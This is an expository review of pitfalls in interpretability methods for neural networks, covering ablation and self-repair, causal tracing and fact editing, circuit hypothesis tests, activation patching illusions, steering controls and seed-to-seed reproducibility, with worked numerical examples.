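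In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this takeover. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of removing each group alone. To check that the backup heads were responsible for the recovery, they removed the name movers and held the backup heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

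To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head both with and without the name movers present, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the name movers were absent. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary one-at-a-time removal and 50% for guessing.

They also used a stricter control than random removal. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much damage their removal caused and in how far it shifted the model's output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers brought the figure down to 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

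A researcher has to specify the first group of heads, so the method can't find redundancy around a component that nobody suspects. Its ranking is also less reliable outside this circuit. It agreed with a direct measurement of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Backup heads also affect how researchers should judge a circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit, run alone, achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. A simpler circuit without any backup heads came even closer to the model, so matching the model's output can't show that a circuit includes everything relevant. They proposed a completeness test, which removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ and compares their performance $F$:

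$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example above, let $C$ and $K$ both be {A}. Removing $K$ leaves the circuit empty, so it outputs 0, while the full model still has B and outputs 1. The test therefore reveals that the circuit is missing B. Wang and colleagues' circuit did well when they chose $K$ at random or removed whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst choices of $K$, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody knows what the circuit is missing in those cases.

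### The hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation to occur.

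McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is removed and the later layers are recomputed. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

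When researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally push the leading answer down, did so less once that answer had lost support. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

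The model compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but this self-repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to follow simple rules or have a single explanation.

Perhaps 30% of it didn't come from other heads or neurons at all. Before computing its logits, a language model divides its final activations by a number $S$ that reflects their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller too, and everything that remains is amplified. If nothing else reacts, the logit changes by

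$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. The effect also depends on the replacement value. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation increased the amplification on every token they examined, while resampling increased it on about 91%.

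Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that other components react to a loss. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements as true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps and measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the answer. For 68 of them, the contribution depended on the dose $\lambda$ and roughly followed a straight line:

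$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

In 52 cases $\gamma$ was negative, so the direction counteracted the main neurons. If own is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, the contribution is −0.3 in the intact model and 0.2 when $\lambda = 0$. The same rule produces both values, and removing the main neurons only removes what the direction was counteracting. A researcher who compared only these two measurements would think that a dormant backup had switched on.

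This explanation is simpler than Rushing and Nanda's, and it fits the late layers that McGrath and colleagues saw suppressing the leading answer. But the evidence for it comes from one task and a partial check on the indirect-object circuit, where seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule. It also doesn't make ablation more reliable, because the measured damage still understates the removed component's contribution, whether a backup component activates or an opposing one weakens.

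### Transistors for Donkey Kong

Removing a component can also make it look more specialised than it is. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers whose workings engineers know completely. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". In an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

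Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were needed by only one game. By the usual logic of such experiments, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs would be interpreted as specialized for Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and one game may happen to need an operation that the other two don't. Donkey Kong really does rely on that transistor, but the transistor's function isn't specific to the game, and a fourth game might need it too. Likewise, the neuron in Saphra's example whose removal ruins a model's French may not be specific to French.

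Unlike in a neural network, an engineer can trace exactly how disabling a transistor affects the chip. Saphra warned that later layers in a network may fail only because ablation has put them into an unfamiliar state. Rushing and Nanda distinguish self-repair from "downstream breakage", where later components work less well after a head is removed and the logit falls by more than the head's direct contribution. They did not study breakage further. Some of it may be legitimate evidence, because a later component may need the specific information that the removed head supplied, but the size of the drop alone isn't enough to tell this apart from a general disturbance.

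A removal is better evidence of a specific function if it harms only the behaviour in question, so it helps to measure other behaviours too. The Donkey Kong transistors would pass this test, however, because there were only three games to compare. Jonas and Kording suggest that their experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. Gong and colleagues checked how much their removals changed GPT-2 Small's predictions on unrelated text. Removing the name movers and the eight heads found by their method changed these predictions less than removing the name movers and eight random heads (0.14 against 0.24 on a standard measure of the difference between probabilities).

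### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that the best layer to edit when changing a fact is the layer that stores it, using GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

Researchers use causal tracing to locate facts by restoring activations instead of removing them. In one example, a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one place in the network, usually across several neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability recovers. If it rises to 0.47, the tracing effect is $(0.47 - 0.001)/(0.923 - 0.001)$, or about 0.51.

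Hase and colleagues measured the tracing effect at different layers for 652 facts that GPT-J got right. They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of a single layer, to make the model give a false answer. Their main measure of success was the increase in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest increase possible.

ROME's developers chose to edit layer 6 because average tracing effects were large in the early to middle layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best for facts that tracing locates there. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6 was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

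This may be partly because ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results when they used other editing methods, measured success differently, or located facts by setting activations to zero. They also tried erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model answer the noisy prompt correctly, a task that closely resembles tracing itself. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

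There are several possible replies in defense of the view that tracing locates facts, and Hase and colleagues raise some of them. One is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model answers, whereas editing shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer, so the two methods may give different results without either being wrong. Another is that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what is stored in others. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also credit tracing with the useful finding that, on average, layers of ordinary neurons play an important part at the last word of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other words.

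With these replies, the claim about where the fact is stored can still hold, but researchers lose a common way of confirming it. They often edit the component they have identified and treat success as proof that they found the right one. If an edit works nearly as well in layers where tracing finds little of the fact, its success in the chosen layer is weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

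The experiments cover short factual statements in English and two models, the larger of which is GPT-J. They do not show whether locating facts more precisely, down to groups of neurons or directions, would guide editing better.

### Testing published circuits

A claim about a whole circuit combines several claims about removal. Removing everything else should leave the behaviour intact, removing the circuit should destroy it, and removing any part of the circuit should matter. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these requirements into three strict statistical tests:

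- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other. The test allows the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the score of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit and assume to be useless.

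The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers into which researchers had compiled simple programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code. Both are small circuits in toy transformers. The indirect-object circuit and the greater-than circuit are in GPT-2 Small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

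| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |

The circuits were far from minimal. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either much less faithful to the model.

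A circuit can fail a strict test and still have value, so they also compared the four circuits with random ones. Larger random circuits are harder to outperform because they are more likely to contain the whole proposed circuit. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The other two outperformed random circuits with 30%. For all four, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include parts of the proposed one, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

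The damage from removing a circuit can depend on the values that replace its activations. For the two circuits in GPT-2 Small, replacing activations throughout the model with those from an altered sentence did less damage than replacing them only in the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation, which sets activations to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

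Passing the equivalence and independence tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A circuit passes them when the data reveal no clear discrepancy, which is more likely when there are few data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real discrepancy. The compiled programs show that a correct circuit can pass all three tests, but not that every circuit that passes is correct. In the A-or-B example, {A} would pass the equivalence test because it gives the same output as the full model on every input, but it would fail the independence test because B still copies the input after A is removed.

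## What does inserting a pattern show?

Researchers can also test a component by inserting an activation instead of removing one. With activation patching, for example, they might run a model on "The Colosseum is in" but give one component the activation it had for "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", this suggests that the network uses the component to recall where a landmark is, but the inserted activation could also have changed the output through a path that the network doesn't normally use.

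### Patching and steering along a direction

A researcher can patch a whole component or only one direction within it. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $s$ is the component's activation on the source sentence and $t$ its activation on the target sentence, the patched activation is

$$t' = t + (v\cdot s - v\cdot t)\,v$$

The patched activation has the same component along $v$ as the source activation and otherwise matches the target activation. To find $v$, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains $v$ until patching along it changes the output as intended. This training rewards the right output regardless of how the network produces it.

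Steering doesn't need a source sentence. As *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains, researchers commonly average a model's activations over prompts that express a concept and subtract the average over prompts that don't. They then add a multiple of this difference, $d$, to the activations on a new prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

If either intervention works, the later layers respond to the inserted value. To conclude that the network normally relies on the direction, a researcher also has to assume that the activation varies along it in ordinary runs and that the later layers respond to this variation.

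### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can seem to meet both conditions when no part of it meets both. Take a component with two units, $p$ and $q$. Unit $p$ is 2 if a sentence has some property and −2 if it doesn't, but no later component reads $p$. The later layers do read $q$, but $q$ is 0 on every sentence. Patching from a sentence with the property, $(2, 0)$, into one without it, $(-2, 0)$, gives:

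| What the researcher patches | Activation $(p, q)$ afterwards | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Only $p$ | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Only $q$ | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 2) | 2 |

The two activations differ by $2\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal direction, so the patch adds $(2, 2)$. This difference comes entirely from $p$, but the patch also adds 2 to $q$, giving $q$ a value that no sentence produces. Makelov and colleagues call $p$ causally disconnected and $q$ dormant.

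In their three-unit network, such a patch produces exactly the same output as a correct one. The output is twice the second hidden unit plus the third. For an input of 1, the hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$, so the output is 1. Patching along the sum of the first two units from a run on the input 5 changes the hidden units to $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. Patching the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, also gives 5.

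Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. To avoid predicting the repeated name, the model uses a signal for whether that name came first or second at the start of the sentence. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add this signal to the running total of the layers' results, and the name movers read it in later layers. The 3,072 ordinary neurons of layer 8 lie between these heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found that they contribute little to the task. They affect the rest of the model only through 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations are disconnected, like $p$.

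With DAS, they found one direction in these neurons and another in the running total after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how far the logit difference fell, where more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average, and how often the model actually predicted the wrong name:

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference (%) | Wrong name predicted (%) |
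|---|---|---|
| All layer 8 neurons | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the neurons | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole running total | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction in the running total | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the first direction's effect depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself, and patching all the neurons at once made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the running total passed the same checks. No part of the running total is strictly disconnected, so for this comparison Makelov and colleagues treated whatever the three name movers can't read as disconnected.

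They then repeated the search in a layer with random weights, adding the change in its output to the output of the real layer 8. The direction they found had an even stronger effect. They concluded that such a direction exists because of where the layer is in the network, not because of what the layer has learned. Any layer of neurons between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it probably contains such a direction, because its neurons respond to the signal and its output weights can write in the signal's direction.

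The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 is nearly equivalent to changing the activations along one such direction. This supports their explanation of why edits can work in layers that don't store the fact.

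Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the disconnected part of the direction, patching the whole component for comparison, and measuring how much each part varies across ordinary inputs. Searching in the running total is also safer, because no earlier component can bypass it. Finally, they recommend checking which components write to the direction and which read from it. The direction in the running total had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

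### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the main check can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, the good direction is the third unit, $(0, 0, 1)$. Part of it, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, is disconnected, since $2\times(-0.4)+0.8=0$. Patching along the remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, from the input 5 into the input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is lost.

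This calculation uses the remainder without rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss, and the output is 5 again. The rescaled check doesn't help Makelov and colleagues here either, because it also gives 5 for the illusory direction. The toy network is too simple to show whether the check works, because its output depends on only one combination of the hidden units, so both directions leave the same remainder.

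The two groups agree on the main measurements in GPT-2 Small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching the running total produced the intended answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the layer 8 neurons. They interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. They distrust the logit difference because it can halve without changing the answer, as when a patch lowers the probability of one name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component that halves the difference is significant even if it rarely changes the answer, because four heads write the position signal and three others read it.

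Wu and colleagues' criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return one known answer. Many directions could do this without representing anything general about facts. The position experiment avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and sentence patterns.

Their broader objection is to the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so they see no reason why a good direction should exclude that variation. If patching reveals an unexpected path, they consider this a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no general definition of a true explanation. Layer 8 might contain two position signals that normally cancel and that patching separates, but they consider this unlikely, partly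 because similar cancellation would have to occur in many other layers.

They also admit that, in the toy network, a different choice of axes would make the illusory direction the one that carries the input. In GPT-2, such a change would have to mix the neurons of one layer with the running total. Their argument therefore assumes that these components are the right units for an explanation. Both groups expect directions like the one in layer 8 to be common, but they still disagree about whether such a direction counts as part of the network's mechanism. The layer 8 direction is at most weak evidence that the network normally relies on that layer for the position signal.

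### Planted pathways

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) take up this distinction in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Their co-author Christopher Potts had also signed the reply. They show that even simple patches can create unnatural activations. Suppose all natural activations lie within 5 units of the origin. Patching the first coordinate of $(5, 0)$ into $(0, 5)$ gives $(5, 5)$, which is about 7.1 units away. They also measured how far activations depart from natural ones under three common methods in real models.

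A departure is harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, but whether it does harm depends on what the researcher is claiming. It may undermine a claim about the network's normal mechanism without undermining a claim that a direction can control the output.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured how often patches succeed through hidden pathways by planting such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' ordinary answers. Switching the pathways off after a successful patch showed whether the patch had depended on them.

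DAS often found the planted pathways. When these pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes at choosing "he" or "she" depended mainly on the pathways. On a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 Small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2 Small, penalising DAS for unusual activations in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%.

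Checking whether the patched activation itself looks natural did not help. On the pronoun task, patches that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than genuine patches were. Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later layers, where they restricted each neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared.

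They applied this test to the original models, without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception came when they barred DAS from using the direction it had already found and the direction of greatest variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the 154 successes on verb agreement then depended on such neurons. The low rate in standard patching is evidence that the problem is rare there, but the test missed nearly all successes through unusual combinations of neurons that each stayed within range. It caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80% to 94% of successes through pathways that pushed single neurons out of range.

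### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also use patching to test a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network sees two pairs of symbols, left and right, and must decide whether the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm might first compute a variable, $L$, for whether the left pair matches, and then compare $L$ with whether the right pair matches.

For the symbols K K M N, $L$ is true and the right pair is unequal, so the algorithm answers "false". For R S T T, $L$ is false. Putting this value into the run on K K M N changes the algorithm's answer to "true", because neither pair now counts as equal. A researcher makes the corresponding patch in the network and checks whether its answer changes too. This is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such patches after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm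 does after the matching change. If interventions on the network and the algorithm always have matching effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

The researcher has to specify how the network's activations correspond to variables such as $L$. DAS uses a linear map, which in effect rotates the axes of the activations and assigns some of the new axes to each variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then match any network, under five conditions:

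- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
- in every layer, some activation can produce each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct activation and each answer has some activation that produces it, an unrestricted map can pair each input's activation with whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

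In practice they could often learn such a map, even for networks that didn't meet the last condition. With a flexible map, accuracy on the pairs task exceeded 80% in a small network with random weights. On the indirect-object task, they tested an algorithm that stores the order of the names and then picks one. Its accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models. The version with 410 million parameters begins to learn this task around step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every checkpoint, including step 0.

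Flexible maps also erased differences between layers. On the pairs task, a flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy in all three layers of a trained network, while linear maps had much lower accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones. The linear result alone might suggest that the third layer no longer contains the variables. The exception was one algorithm that copied the first symbol before computing the answer, for which accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map wasn't powerful enough for it.

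Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again. In the Pythia model, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only at the end of training, roughly following the model's own progress on the task. But this restriction assumes the network represents its variables linearly, so a failed match might only mean the assumption is wrong. Linear maps can also contribute to the accuracy themselves, since their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own.

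The assumption has some support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents such a variable non-linearly, though it cites small networks that do. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, a trade-off researchers also faced with probes.

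Testing on new material also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy on the indirect-object task was low. A match that holds only for names used in training is weak evidence of how the network handles names in general.

### Controls for steering

Steering can fail or mislead even when its direction comes from a sensible comparison. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews work in which unrelated biases accounted for much of the effect, and in which steering towards some concepts had the opposite effect. A large enough change in almost any direction may also alter the output, so researchers compare steering with changes of the same size in other directions.

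Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show why the choice of directions matters. They gave Qwen and Llama models prompts with examples of a task, such as translating words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer made sense. They then added a steering vector built from the outputs of attention heads on correct prompts. In the table, 0 means no improvement, and 1 is the gain from copying the activations of the correct prompt into the chosen layer and all later ones:

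| Inserted at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector, at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Three other meaningful directions, same size | 0.612 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | also −0.316 to 0.085 |

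If the vector had been compared only with a random direction, it would have looked specific to its task in both models. Comparisons with three other meaningful directions support this conclusion for Llama but undermine it for Qwen. Two of these directions pointed from the shuffled prompts towards the correct ones, so they may also have carried information about the task. The third was the steering vector for a different task, and in Qwen it worked at least as well as the vector for the intended task.

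Even in Llama, the result doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction this way. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the natural change between prompts in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, and at natural size they had almost no effect. But inserting the activation from the correct prompt at a single layer also had almost no effect, so the natural signal may be spread over several layers or word positions.

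Random directions can also change a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered a model's stories towards or away from social events, a random direction lowered the measured rate by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Compared with the random direction, steering at the highest strength still raised the rate by 33.9 points one way and lowered it by 24.9 the other. According to the paper, one random direction can't represent all the others.

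Testing a vector on unrelated prompts can help identify what it does. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested a vector meant to make a model use analogies. Random vectors of equal size left an overall score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. The researchers suspected that the vector might only simplify the text, so they also tried it on creative-writing prompts that didn't call for analogies. The answers became longer and contained more analogies, which is evidence against that explanation.

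A vector can also pass the random control but have the wrong label. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that some vectors for mathematical concepts, when applied strongly, made a model produce text in which 94% of the words were connectives such as "so", "therefore" and "then". Random directions didn't do this, so the effect was specific to the vectors. But the vectors produced the style of a mathematical derivation rather than the concepts.

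Another way to check the label is to see whether promoting one concept also promotes others. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) studied a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and changed which experts the model used. Of the nine concepts tested, religion and money had strong effects, and promoting either one boosted its own words more than those of other concepts. Law had a weak effect that did not extend to a separate list of legal words, and changing the experts did not reliably steer the model toward the other six.

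Shih and colleagues also devised a more demanding test, which checks whether the model computes with the inserted value. They trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the activation that represented this part but left the written text unchanged. If the model uses the activation as its record of the state, the next state should be the result of applying the next move to the edited value.

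This happened in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit hadn't just inserted a fixed answer. Ordinary steering, tested on the first set of rules, produced the intended next state 64% of the time, but at most about 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the directions the successful edits had used.

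## Would another training run produce the same pattern?

Ablation and patching test one trained network, so even a well-supported result may describe an accident of that network's training. Training with a different seed produces different weights, often with about the same performance. Researchers therefore train the network again and look for the pattern in the new network to learn whether it comes from the training procedure or only from one run.

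They can't simply look in the same place. In the two-unit network from the beginning, where $a$ and $b$ both copy the input, another run could just as well have produced

$$a = x, \qquad b = x, \qquad y = 0\cdot a + 1\cdot b$$

Now $b$ is crucial and $a$ is incidental. In this second run, the output no longer depends on $a$, but in both runs it depends on one of the two copies. The order of neurons in a layer is also arbitrary. If two neurons swap places and keep their connections, the network computes the same thing, so "neuron 221" in one run has no special relation to neuron 221 in another. Researchers have to match the parts of the two networks by what they do before comparing them.

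### Twenty-five copies of BERT

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about one trained network (an "artifact") from claims about the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, which helps explain why most researchers study a single copy.

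Measured gender bias, for example, varied widely between copies of BERT from different training runs. A classifier used BERT's activations to decide whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. Its accuracy was 62.6% across the copies, give or take 1.2 points. The bias score was the correlation between the classifier's gender leaning for each occupation and that occupation's real gender balance, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one copy could have reported almost no bias or a strong one, and could not have detected the problem from the accuracy.

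A claim about the effect of further training was more robust. Sellam and colleagues trained each copy further on text with some gendered pronouns swapped, and the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.26. They could compare each copy's score before and after this training, so the large differences between copies mattered less.

A few runs can't rule out exceptions. If a share $q$ of all runs lacks a pattern, the probability that $n$ runs all show it is $(1-q)^n$. For five runs, this is about 5% when $q$ is 0.45. So even if a pattern appears in five runs out of five, nearly half of all runs might lack it. If it appears in 25 out of 25, the share that might lack it, using the same 5% threshold, is about 11%.

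### Repeating only the analysis

A check that takes less compute is to repeat the analysis on the same network, for instance with a new seed for the sparse autoencoder or a new sample of prompts. Any disagreement between the results then comes from the method or from the data used to apply it.

Barez and colleagues recommend running the method several times and measuring how similar the results are. If $K$ runs give the sets of findings $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the stability is the average similarity over all pairs of runs:

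$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(R_i, R_j)$$

A simple measure of similarity between two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose three searches return the heads {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. The first and third sets are identical, and each shares two of four heads with the second, so the stability, averaged over the three pairs, is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3$, or about 0.67.

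Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and varied only the initial weights. They paired each feature with its best counterpart in the other autoencoder, using both the weights that determine when a feature is active and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if both comparisons gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Two identical directions have a similarity of 1, and two perpendicular ones have 0.)

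Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. The proportion of unmatched features fell only slowly as Paulo and Belrose compared more autoencoders. With nine on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the others.

Many of these unmatched features had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its nearest partner in the other autoencoder was active on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Features found by more autoencoders had better descriptions on average, but a clear description did not guarantee that a feature would reappear.

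A feature with no match in another run isn't necessarily false, because the same activations can have several good descriptions. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape. One autoencoder with four features might learn red, blue, square and circle, while another might learn red square, blue square, red circle and blue circle. Both can reproduce every activation exactly if they may use up to two features at a time. Paulo and Belrose therefore call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

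Overlap was lower for autoencoders with more features and increased with longer training. An older design that penalizes total activation was more stable than a newer one that allows a fixed number of active features. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% overlap with small autoencoders of the older design.

Circuit searches can be just as variable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) repeats a search on one model and one task, varying only choices that appear in published work. The resulting circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so they carried some information about the model. But their functions agreed hardly more than chance would predict (0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

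*Certified Circuits* (2026) makes the search for circuits much more repeatable. It uses 1,000 random deletions to find circuits that remain the same under limited changes to the data. Over 40 repetitions on 100 classes of images, the average overlap between circuits was 0.97. This solves the problem of repeatability for one network, but it doesn't show whether a retrained network would have the same circuit.

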